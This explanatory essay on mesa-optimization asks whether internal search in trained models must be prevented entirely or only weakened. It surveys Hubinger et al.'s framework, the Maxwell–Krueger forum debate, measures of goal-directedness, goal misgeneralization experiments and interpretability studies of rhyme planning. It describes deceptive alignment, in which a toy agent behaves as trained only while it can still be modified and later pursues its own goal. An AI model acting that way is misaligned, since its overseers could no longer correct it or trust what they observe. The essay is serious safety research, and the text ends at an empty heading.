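# Whether mesa-optimization must be stopped completely, or whether partial suppression is enough

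## What is mesa-optimization, and how did the question of stopping it only partly arise?

Mesa-optimization occurs when a trained machine learning model runs an optimization process of its own. Training is itself an optimization process, in which an algorithm, usually gradient descent, adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to improve its score on an objective that people chose. The trained model may also search through possible actions or plans for the ones that do best by some standard. Nobody specifies that standard, and it may differ from the training objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and argued that this difference could make advanced AI systems dangerous.

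It is less clear what to do about it. A strict answer is that training must never produce a model of this kind. A looser answer is that such a model is tolerable if its search stays weak, short-sighted or confined to one domain, or if the model has no reason to take control of the world. The looser answer came up in a 2020 online discussion that used the 2019 paper's terms.

### The maze agent

One of the paper's toy examples is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. Training gives it a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The training process is the *base optimizer*, and reaching doors is the base objective.

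The finished agent could work in two ways. It might follow learned heuristics, such as "turn back at a dead end", that give good moves in familiar mazes without comparing alternatives. Or it might generate several routes through the maze, estimate where each one leads and follow the one that ranks highest. An agent that compares routes this way is a *mesa-optimizer*, and whatever it ranks them by is its *mesa-objective*. The prefix is the opposite of "meta", as Evan Hubinger explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). A meta-optimizer sits above another optimizer and tunes it, while a mesa-optimizer sits below the process that made it. The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

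Now suppose that every door in the training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn exactly the same reward, so training cannot select between them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may walk past the door to the nearest red object. It would still navigate the new maze competently, but it would not be pursuing the goal its designers intended.

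Hubinger and colleagues write the structure of the problem in two lines. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and π for a policy, meaning a way of behaving. If the mesa-optimizer is good enough to find the best policy by its own lights, then

θ* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Training picks the parameters whose behavior scores best on the base objective, and that behavior is whatever scores best on the mesa-objective. Training never scores the mesa-objective itself, only the behavior it produces on the training data. Once training is over, the base objective no longer constrains what the model does. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. *Outer alignment* is the more familiar problem of choosing a base objective that captures what people want.

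Evolution is the best-known example of this. Natural selection favors organisms that pass on their genes. Plants rely on fixed responses, but humans have brains that compare plans, and people plan for food, company and sex more than for spreading their genes. Scott Alexander, in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, points out that the sex drive was a reliable stand-in for reproduction until contraception, and that learning why the drive evolved does not make a person want children instead. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) offers evolution as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but says the comparison probably breaks down under close scrutiny.

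*Deceptive alignment* is the worst version. Suppose the training mazes start to include blue doors, and the agent, which still ranks routes by redness, understands that training will alter it if it goes for the red objects. Its best plan is to walk to the doors for as long as training lasts. The paper's example uses a three-by-three grid, where corner A stands for the door and corner B for a red object. The agent runs five times, and training can change it only after each of the first two runs. If it heads for B at once, training corrects it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B on the remaining runs, it reaches B three times.

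Hubinger and colleagues say this can happen only if the mesa-optimizer has an objective that extends past the next update to its parameters, has some model of what training is selecting for, and expects the threat of modification to end at some point. An agent that cares only about the present run has no reason to pretend, which is why short-sightedness is so often proposed as a safeguard.

### What counts as an optimizer

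All of this depends on what counts as an optimizer. The paper defines one as a system that internally searches through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, which the system explicitly represents within itself.

Whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on how it works internally, regardless of what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Training optimizes an ordinary image classifier heavily for accuracy, but the classifier generally runs no optimization of its own, so it usually isn't an optimizer either. A planning program that searches through possible plans and picks the best one is an optimizer, and so is gradient descent.

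The definition therefore classifies a system as an optimizer or not, without measuring how much it optimizes. An agent that compares two routes one step ahead satisfies it as fully as one that compares a million plans stretching over years. The definition is also hard to apply. The same paper acknowledges that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that people can see too little of what happens inside neural networks to say with confidence whether a given one qualifies. Abram Demski later argued, in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, that the most useful definition would not require explicit search.

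### Two remedies

The paper separates two dangers. The first is that a powerful search might arise where nobody intended one, and push to extremes that the system's designers never considered. The second is that the search might have the wrong objective. The remedy for the first is to keep mesa-optimizers from arising, and the remedy for the second is to align the ones that do.

For Hubinger and colleagues, the best remedy depends on facts that nobody had in 2019. If advanced systems are very unlikely to contain mesa-optimizers, there is nothing to fix. If mesa-optimizers are likely and hard to prevent, developers have to solve both inner and outer alignment. If they are likely but preventable, it may be better to build systems without them and leave inner alignment unsolved. Prevention could also let developers use a less perfect base objective, because a model that runs no search of its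 own is less likely to drive a slightly wrong objective to a disastrous extreme.

Aligning mesa-optimizers is difficult because, as with the red doors, many different mesa-objectives fit the same training data, and most of them are not the intended one. A deceptively aligned model also passes every test in training. Preventing mesa-optimizers has a problem that bears directly on partial suppression. Penalizing a model for using a lot of computation should discourage internal search, but the paper calls such a penalty a double-edged sword. If a mesa-optimizer forms anyway, the penalty will push it to save computation, and a crude proxy for the base objective takes less computation to pursue than the objective itself. The penalty might therefore produce fewer mesa-optimizers but make those that do form less aligned.

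The paper comes close a couple of times to asking whether developers could settle for a weak mesa-optimizer. It treats optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world as the most worrying, which implies that some mesa-optimizers are less worrying than others. It also suggests that heavy optimization during training might prevent *strong* optimization inside the model, wording that leaves room for weak optimization. But its conclusion does not list weakening a mesa-optimizer as an option.

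### The 2020 exchange

John Maxwell took this idea further in a forum post titled *Why GPT wants to mesa-optimize & how we might change this*, dated 19 September 2020 in the forum's index of posts on mesa-optimization. The post was about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, which learned by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text.

Maxwell started from beam search, a standard method for generating text. A program that always picks the most likely next word can reach a dead end. In a rhyming poem about cheeses, for example, it might end a line with "orange", which nothing rhymes with. Beam search keeps several partial continuations, multiplies the word probabilities along each, and drops all but the best few at every step. Maxwell argued that a model that did something like this internally would predict real poems better, since poets avoid dead ends, and so training would push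 models toward it. He was unsure how often such cases come up. He also allowed that a model might simply learn which words are easy to rhyme, a heuristic that would be much less concerning.

He worried that a model might learn to plan in one task and then apply that ability somewhere nobody expected. Training text contains chess problems, for example, and a model that looks ahead in order to continue them has acquired a general ability to plan.

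David Krueger, a deep learning and AI alignment researcher then posting as capybaralet, doubted the premise. He wrote that if a model already has the correct probability for each next word, looking ahead cannot improve on it, because that probability already accounts for the possible futures. He granted that a network that has to estimate the probability in a single pass might approximate beam search to do so. Maxwell replied that this was the possibility he had in mind. Krueger still saw no great need for concern until the lookahead began to include things outside the intended software environment, such as the hardware or the people around it.

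Maxwell asked whether there was an easy way to detect that moment, or to confine the lookahead to particular domains. If not, he thought, it might be simpler to prevent mesa-optimization in the first place.

Krueger answered with what he called intuitions. He thought stopping mesa-optimization completely seemed "mad hard" and that managing the system's incentives was the best approach. This would probably keep working up to something like a million times human intelligence, but probably not forever. By managing incentives he meant removing whatever makes it useful for a system to pursue control as a means to its ends. For example, while a system still knows little about its physical surroundings, its developers could train it on a fixed dataset instead of data they gather as it runs, giving it less chance to learn about them. He worried that a system with a good enough model of the world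 might work out that it should control things as well as predict them, though he did not think knowledge of the world was dangerous in itself.

Maxwell had written in the post that he suspected mesa-optimization was not all-or-nothing, and that it would matter how refined the internal search was and how readily the model used it. He later told Krueger that stopping it "incompletely" seemed pretty useful. He remarked to another commenter that, in a trivial sense, a network may be optimizing every time it determines which parts of its input to attend to. Maxwell had just proposed several training schemes to prevent mesa-optimization, and he thought prevention was more tractable than Krueger did. He was less optimistic about incentives, partly because training involves chance and can produce a search that the incentives do not favor.

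The exchange ended soon afterwards with a remark that the two were talking past each other a bit, which was partly true. Neither man claimed that safety requires complete prevention, but they disagreed about what to suppress. Maxwell wanted to reduce the amount of search, even if some remained, while Krueger was willing to leave the search alone and remove its incentives to influence the world.

Maxwell and Krueger had raised three partial measures. Maxwell's training schemes aimed to limit lookahead, and he also raised the question of restricting the domain in which it operates. Krueger proposed removing incentives for control. He was not quite consistent about how the last two measures relate. He first wrote that managing incentives would not confine lookahead to particular domains, but later wrote that in practice it could.

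### What each side would have to show

Neither offered an experiment, and the 2019 paper calls itself speculative. We can still say what evidence would settle the matter.

Anyone who insists on complete prevention needs a training method that produces useful systems without mesa-optimizers, because developers will otherwise use another method. They also need a way to check that the method worked, which is hard without a clear definition of a mesa-optimizer. Finally, they need a reason to think that even a weak mesa-optimizer is dangerous. Showing that weak search tends to become strong with a little more training might be enough.

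Maxwell's position holds only if danger falls as the search gets weaker and the search stays weak. Hubinger and colleagues describe the kind of case that would refute it. A cleaning robot has the mesa-objective of minimizing the amount of stuff in existence, and it wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. It cleans well until its understanding of the world improves, and then it stops. The robot behaved well only because of a limitation, so becoming more capable made it less safe. A defender of partial suppression has to show that limits on the search's depth or domain are more likely to last than the robot's false belief.

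The hard step for Krueger is to show that removing the incentive for control from the training setup also removes it from the mesa-objective. Developers can avoid rewarding control over the world during training. But training selects only on behavior, so a model that never had an opportunity to take control may still have learned an objective that control would serve. Krueger would also need a way to recognize when the method stops working, since he expects it to fail eventually and the figure of a million times human intelligence was a guess.

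## Is internal optimization all or nothing, and is search the dangerous part?

Partial suppression makes sense only if a model can contain more or less internal optimization, but the 2019 definition does not allow for degrees. Abram Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* replaced that definition's dividing line with a continuum.

### From brute force to lookup tables

Demski lists six kinds of strategy, which a shop's pricing program can illustrate. At a price of p dollars the shop sells 100 − p units, so it takes in p(100 − p) dollars, and the best price is 50. The program could get there in any of these ways:

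1. Brute-force search: it works out the takings at every whole-dollar price from 1 to 99 and keeps the highest.
2. Heuristic search: it tries a few widely spaced prices, then looks more closely around the best of them.
3. Search that exploits the structure of the problem: it checks whether takings are still rising at the middle of the range, discards the half that cannot hold the peak, and repeats. This takes about seven checks.
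4. Direct calculation: calculus puts the peak where 100 − 2p = 0, so the program solves for p and compares nothing.
5. A decision tree: a few learned questions, such as whether the product is new and whether the shop is busy, lead to a price.
6. A lookup table: it reads 50 off a stored list.

All six methods produce the same price, but they differ once customers change. If the shop now sells only 80 − p units at price p, the best price is 40. A program that searches or calculates will find it as soon as it has the new figures, while the lookup table will still give 50. Demski asks where on this list optimization stops, and proposes that nobody needs to decide, because a theory of inner alignment can cover the whole range.

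It is hard to say what counts as search. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out that people disagree about whether natural selection qualifies, and that humans seldom go through complete solutions one by one. Someone planning a long trip works out early that any plan will involve a flight and a way to the airport, so they can rule out most itineraries without looking at them. A network that worked like this might never hold a list of candidate plans for a researcher to find, which would make it hard to verify that a model contains no search at all.

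### Selection and control

Demski had already argued, in *Selection vs Control*, that people use "optimization" for two different things and that the 2019 paper covers only one of them. In *selection*, a process can produce an option, evaluate it and try another, and only the final choice counts. In *control*, a system gets one run through the world and every step counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to correct its course as it flies because it can't try several paths and keep the best one.

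A bottle cap does neither selection nor control. A thermostat uses a sensor, a heater and a target to control a room's temperature, without comparing options. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat with no target written down anywhere. A guided missile may use a simple model of its target's movements, but it probably steers by formula. A chess program also has to control something, since it can't take back a move in a real game, but it does so by selection, comparing a great many possibilities before each move. Of these examples, the 2019 definition includes only the chess program. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere earlier in this list.

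Search takes place inside a model of the world, so a system can search extensively and still achieve nothing if its model is inaccurate. A system can also control events effectively without searching. Reducing the amount of search in a network therefore may not reduce the network's influence by the same amount.

### Ways to be a partial optimizer

A mesa-optimizer can be limited in several ways. The maze agent that ranks routes by redness might search to a shallow depth, looking two junctions ahead instead of twenty, or in a narrow domain, planning routes through mazes and nothing else. Its preference for red might sit in one component that the route search uses, or be spread across hundreds of rules about when to turn, so that no part of the network explicitly represents the objective. In 2020, John Maxwell added that models can also differ in how refined their search is and how readily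 they use it. The maze agent might compare routes badly, or only when its familiar rules give no answer.

Ordinary machines can have some of these properties without the others. A chess program looks far ahead, but only within a tiny domain, and a thermostat has an explicit target but no lookahead. A safety measure can therefore reduce one property without changing the others.

Depth and breadth may tend to grow together, though. NicholasKees and janus suggest that a system which solves a hard problem by splitting it into smaller ones needs a search procedure that accepts a different target for each piece. Even training for a single purpose would then favor a search that can be pointed at many targets. If that is right, a network that plans deeply in one domain may already contain most of what it needs to plan in others, and restricting it to that domain would work only as long as nothing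 pointed the search elsewhere.

### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed to measure optimization by how small a target it hits. Rank all the possible outcomes by some objective. The optimization power behind the actual outcome is then

bits = −log₂(share of possible outcomes that are at least as good)

An outcome in the top half counts as 1 bit of optimization, an outcome in the top quarter counts as 2, and each further bit halves the share of outcomes that qualify.

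Suppose an agent generates 1,024 plans at random and carries out the best one. Only about one random plan in 1,024 is that good, and 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so the search provides about 10 bits of optimization. Halving the search to 512 plans removes only one bit. To reduce the agent to 5 bits, its developers would have to limit it to 32 plans, a cut of about 97%. Bits measure how rare an outcome is, and a rarer outcome is not necessarily more harmful. Still, the arithmetic suggests that weakening an optimizer by limiting the number of options it considers requires a severe limit.

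Even that may not work, because comparing options isn't the only source of bits. NicholasKees and janus give the example of chess masters, who group pieces into familiar formations and recall positions from real games much better than novices do, but lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Their concepts leave out most of the arrangements that never come up in play, so they have far fewer possibilities to think about. Similarly, an agent whose learned heuristics suggested only plans from the best 1,024th of all plans would have 10 bits before it compared anything. Comparing two of its suggestions would bring it to only about 11, so a penalty on search would have little effect on it.

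The measure also doesn't depend on how the program found the outcome. A price of 50 dollars is the best of 99 and so scores 6.6 bits, whether the program found it by brute force or read it off a list. Someone also has to decide what the possible outcomes are. Selection has a set of options to count, but in control only one thing ever happens, so the count depends on a judgment about what else could have happened.

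### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

Bits measure how well an outcome scores on some objective, but a high score may be luck. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure whether the system is pursuing that objective. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are entitled to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it. The proposed measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), quantifies how much attributing the objective to the system helps predict its behavior.

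To compute it, a researcher picks a candidate goal and models a range of imaginary agents that pursue it with every degree of competence, each behaving as randomly as its competence allows. The researcher then finds the imaginary agent that best predicts the real system, and checks how much better it predicts than pure chance:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behavior, π′ is one of the imaginary agents, d is a decision, s is what the system knows when it decides, n is the number of options, and the sum is over all decisions.

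The paper's example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting imaginary mouse does the same, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Choosing by coin toss gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 (one bit), the maximum for a single two-way choice. A mouse that always goes the other way also scores 0.69, because its choices depend just as much on where the cheese is.

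MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG on CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without going over a cliff while wind pushes it around. The MEG score fell toward zero as they mixed more random moves into a good policy. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that an agent is trying.

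One of their theorems shows that if an agent can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, it must appear at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. Researchers can therefore find signs of a long-range goal without waiting to observe next week's state. But those signs would not show whether the agent cares about next week or is short-sighted and cares only about tomorrow.

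A low MEG can also mean that a system is trying and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated effort from ability:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. They tested each subtask separately to estimate how well a model would do if it used its abilities fully. Suppose random stacking averages 15 cm and a model measuring as carefully as it can would reach 17 cm. If it actually reaches 16.5 cm, it has made three quarters of the possible improvement and scores 0.75. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take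 several measurements of each block, then took only one. The models date from early 2025 or before and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful here because it comes close to measuring what Maxwell meant by how readily a model deploys its optimization. Its main limitation, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, is that it measures only how hard a model pursues the goal in its prompt, whereas a mesa-objective would be some other goal.

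In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids to a goal square. They also trained a small second network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed map showed roughly where the agent and the goal were but often missed walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, so many of the model's mistakes may come from a poor picture of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal. But the researchers could not show that the model uses the reconstructed map to choose its moves, because altering its internal activity changed its moves only when they altered every layer at once.

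Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse that goes after a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behavior may fit all three goals. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random movement looks the same as pursuit of a goal, and whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the researcher sets up the model. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

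This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a model as safe because it scores below a fixed threshold, since describing the goal differently could change the result. It's less of a problem for comparing two versions of a model under the same description, which is mostly what a developer needs when trying to weaken an optimizer.

### Misaligned behavior without search

A system can score highly on MEG without searching for anything. That matters if search isn't what makes misaligned systems dangerous. In *Malign generalization without internal search*, Matthew Barnett gave an example to show that misalignment doesn't require search. Developers train an agent to land a simulated spacecraft. A patch of ground counts as a landing pad if it lies between two flags, but in training the pad is also always red. The agent learns three rules. If there is red ground to the left, it fires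 the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. If the red ground is to the right, it does the reverse. If the red ground is directly below, it fires both at 35%. A simple switch chooses the rule that matches what the agent sees.

This agent does not rank plans or contain an objective. If the landing pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, it will fly competently to the crater. Seeing more clearly would not make it correct itself, because it already locates the red ground accurately.

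The lander is a toy example, but Barnett argued that an agent with the same design could become highly competent, because its switch could call very powerful subroutines, such as ones that prove theorems or find the fastest route to Paris. A commenter objected that finding the fastest route involves search. Barnett agreed, but said the fault would lie in the switch running the wrong subroutine, not in the search.

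Hubinger accepted that toy cases like the lander can happen. He still thought, with some uncertainty, that without optimization, an agent could not become capable enough to pose a serious risk. He considered the agent with powerful subroutines an optimizer whose objective depends on a switch. Barnett replied that one can invent an objective for any system after the fact, and that a tool designed to find the objective behind a search would fail on his agent. Hubinger expected that researchers could read a simple switch without much trouble.

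Barnett is right that a system can be misaligned without containing a misaligned search, but he did not show that a system without search could do great damage. His lander is harmless outside its game, and his more capable agent gets much of its ability from subroutines that search.

In 2022, a team that included David Krueger published an experiment in which a trained network made the same mistake as the lander. The agent played CoinRun, a simple platform game, and earned a reward only for collecting a coin, which stood at the end of each level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent tended to run past it to the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that the designers had specified the goal correctly and the agent learned a different one anyway. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. They could identify it from behavior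 alone, without knowing whether the network searched.

Later work found a partial remedy that doesn't depend on search either. Training normally maximizes the average score over many levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares this with training that minimizes the worst *regret*, the largest gap in any level between the agent's score and the best possible score. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, an agent that always runs to the end loses almost nothing on average, but its regret in that one level is as large as it can be. The paper proves that approximately minimizing the worst regret rules out goal misgeneralization, while approximately maximizing the average score does not. In grid-world experiments, the regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the policy the theory predicts.

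Language models can show a similar pull. In some of their grids, Arghal and colleagues placed a key but no door for it to open. GPT-OSS-20B still picked up the key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

### Does the danger lie in the search or in the goal?

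Demski holds that a system that searches and a system that doesn't are equally concerning if they are equally effective. Inner alignment is supposed to prevent bad outcomes, and an outcome is just as bad whatever algorithm led to it. He makes an exception for completely short-sighted systems, such as a program that answers each question with no regard for what happens next, because they do not steer the world in any direction.

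He also sets out the best reply to his own view. A system with no represented goal may generalize badly in one respect, as the lander did with red ground, but its other mistakes have little reason to favor the same outcome. A spacecraft with separate rules for landing, refueling and sending messages might misread a color in one case and a fuel gauge in another. Such mistakes can cause an accident, but they're unlikely to add up to a sustained effort to get something the designers didn't want. If the system instead represented a goal and consulted it in every situation, that goal would direct its mistakes toward the same end.

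Demski does not think this settles the matter. A capable network can't store a separate rule for every case, so it has to compress what it learns, and the compressed strategies may include habits that serve almost any goal, such as gathering resources. A system can also represent a goal and use it without searching, as the pricing program does when it solves for the best price. Such a system has an important ingredient of deception, because training can improve its score by improving its knowledge of the world without correcting its goal.

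The CoinRun agent made the same mistake in level after level, which is some evidence against the idea that an agent without a represented goal will make inconsistent errors. But nobody knows whether this agent had a represented goal. CoinRun is also a single game, so it doesn't test the reply's prediction that errors will be inconsistent across very different situations.

A system without search may not stay "equally effective" when conditions change. The lookup table was as effective as the search only until demand changed. For most systems, training never covered taking control of something, so a system that can work out new plans has a clear advantage there. Planning also matters for deception, since the agent that visits corner A twice in order to reach corner B three times has to compare the later results of each choice. Demski, who cautions that nobody understands these systems well,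 suggests that control without search could produce severe misalignment but not a betrayal that the system had explicitly planned. Removing search should therefore make a model safer, though it would not make the model aligned.

How much safer a model becomes when search is suppressed depends on how much of its ability comes from search. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that this share may be small. Search takes up computation and memory that a network of fixed size could use for a better policy, so there is no general reason for training to favor search, though it may well favor control. If that is right, a developer could remove all the search from a network and leave most of its abilities intact, along with whatever goals they serve.

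This is a problem for Maxwell's plan to limit lookahead, because training that shortens the maze agent's lookahead would not change its preference for red. Demski still thinks the aim is to prevent misaligned control in general, but he allows that explicitly represented goals may be easier to build a theory around and to prevent systematically.

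## Do trained networks plan internally today?

Maxwell argued in 2020 that language models would learn to look ahead, but he was guessing. Researchers have since examined several trained networks and found planning in some of them, usually over a few words or moves and usually in a form that serves only one task.

### The argument from beam search

In Maxwell's poem about cheeses, the likeliest next word, "orange", was a dead end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model gives "orange" a probability of 70% and "marigold" 30%. It then tries to continue both versions. The best rhyming line it can find has a probability of 1% after "orange" and 10% after "marigold". Beam search multiplies the probabilities along each path:

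orange: 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007

marigold: 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030

"Marigold" is now ahead by more than four to one. Maxwell imagined an amplified model that does this before every word, then averages its first guess with a second forecast based on the first words of its best continuations. With equal weights, the probability of "marigold" rises from 30% to about 56%, which brings the model's forecast closer to what a poet would write.

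This matters even if nobody builds the amplified model. Each training update moves a network's parameters toward values that would have made the actual next word more probable, which in this case means toward computations that resemble beam search. Maxwell thought that a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, could learn such computations fairly easily. A transformer performs a limited number of steps before it outputs a word, which rules out long iterative methods, but beam search extends its candidates in parallel and needs few steps. The step limit would still restrict how far ahead the network could look.

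One commenter compared predicting text to forecasting the weather, where errors compound, so a forecast can be excellent for tomorrow and useless for next month. The commenter argued that writers mostly write to tell readers things they could not have guessed, and that the model isn't told who is writing. Its prediction of the next line would therefore soon diverge from the author's and give little help in choosing the current word. Even "orange" could be correct, if the author wanted to show what a dead end looks like. Maxwell answered that lookahead doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it slightly improves the forecast. He also worried that a network that had learned to look one step ahead would be close to learning to look many steps ahead, which the commenter doubted for transformers.

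Krueger's objection, that lookahead adds nothing to a correct probability, follows from the fact that a word's probability is a sum over everything that could come after it:

P(word) = Σ P(word, continuation), summed over all continuations

Maxwell agreed, but pointed out that nothing can improve a perfect predictor. He was talking about networks in training, which are imperfect and remain so when training ends. The first commenter still saw no reason for a network to split its work between a good predictor and a separate lookahead routine, since the routine would use many parameters and help only a little.

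Another commenter thought that models must look ahead constantly, since even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. But a model could choose correctly by tracking larger patterns, such as the idiom it is in the middle of, without trying out continuations. Maxwell classed that as a learned heuristic, which would be harder for a model to reuse in an unexpected domain.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

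*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes an experiment close to Maxwell's example. The researchers gave the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

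To check, the researchers needed to know what the model was representing at each word. Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million *features*, many of which respond to one recognizable concept. They traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit", then tested the result by altering those features in the original model.

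Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". The "rabbit" features also shaped the middle of the line by promoting the word "like", which opens the comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

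This is good evidence that the model chose its rhyme about seven words ahead, but it tells us less about how often models do this. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had written the others without planning or their method had missed the plan. They also say that the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes.

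Among the language-model results, this one comes closest to the 2019 definition of an optimizer, because the model had two candidate words available and used one. But the experiment does not show that the model worked out a line for each candidate and compared the two. The poems also did not reveal a goal of the model's own, since the planned word served the prompt's request for a rhyming couplet.

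### How common is planning in language models?

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic does not publish the model's parameters. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal activity at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the model's activity at the end of the first line of a new couplet. This steered the second line toward the chosen rhyme in every model, though less reliably in the models that were worst at rhyming. When they steered Gemma2 9B from one rhyme to another, it wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing".

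Steering alone does not establish Maar and colleagues' conclusion that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters. In most of the models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line, and altering a model's representation of that word is much like changing the word in the poem. A model that did not plan, and used that word only when it reached the rhyme, would respond in the same way.

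Their other test is more convincing. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to fill the gap, as in "And stood for years, enduring every". Even without the first line, every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. The words before the gap must have been leading up to the rhyme.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters store a plan for the next line's rhyme at the line break. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear". They copied the model's internal state at the line break from the second run into the first, leaving "fright" in place. If the model then rhymed with "fear", it must have been using a plan stored at the line break. When Ma and Rui copied the state at every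 layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 67% of its completions. None of the other 13 models did so in more than 7%.

Those 13 models rhymed by referring back to the first line as they wrote. Yet in the largest of them, a simple classifier trained on the network's activity, called a *probe*, could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, even though the model didn't rely on that information. A researcher who used only probes would therefore have concluded that models were following plans when they weren't. Ma and Rui tested only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is large.

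In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested the choice between "a" and "an" that had come up in 2020. They gave five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a good answer is "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

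Inside the largest model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the model had written the article "an". Switching off such features made the model worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them fivefold corrected many of the mid-sized models' mistakes. To test whether "accountant" might simply be associated with "an", with no planning involved, the researchers strengthened the feature again while holding all the others fixed. Most of the benefit disappeared, so the planned word must have been working partly through other features, including ones that select the article.

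The same models planned much less in couplets. The largest wrote most of its second line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end, features that mark an approaching line ending made it retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before the new rhyme did not make it more likely. In a small minority of couplets, the model seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

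The findings of these studies conflict less than their conclusions. Models often prepare the last few words of a line, which would explain why they could fill the gaps Maar and colleagues gave them. Fewer models choose the rhyme before the line begins. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B do, and Gemma2 9B probably does, since Maar and colleagues could steer it at the line break as well.

A model has less need to plan when it writes ordinary prose than when it writes a poem. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict upcoming words in general text from a model's current activity. The probes became less accurate with each step ahead, and at eight *tokens* (words or pieces of words) they did no better than a guess based on how common each word is. This fits the comparison with the weather, although a simple probe could miss a plan that the network stores in a more complicated form.

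Maxwell feared that lookahead would spread from one domain to others. He suggested in 2020 that if a later model learned to plan its stories, the mechanism would be general enough to serve many writing tasks, because one general mechanism takes fewer parameters than many special ones. Hanna and Ameisen instead found that their models had learned to plan piecemeal, starting with the tasks where planning most improved predictions, and that planning for "an" used different mechanisms from planning a rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads, the components that carry information between words, accounted for most of the effect of steering a rhyme. The heads used for rhymes contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question.

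That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to confine planning to a domain, but it may not last. Both studies found that planning increases with model size, and the models they tested are far less capable than the leading models of October 2026.

### Networks that play games

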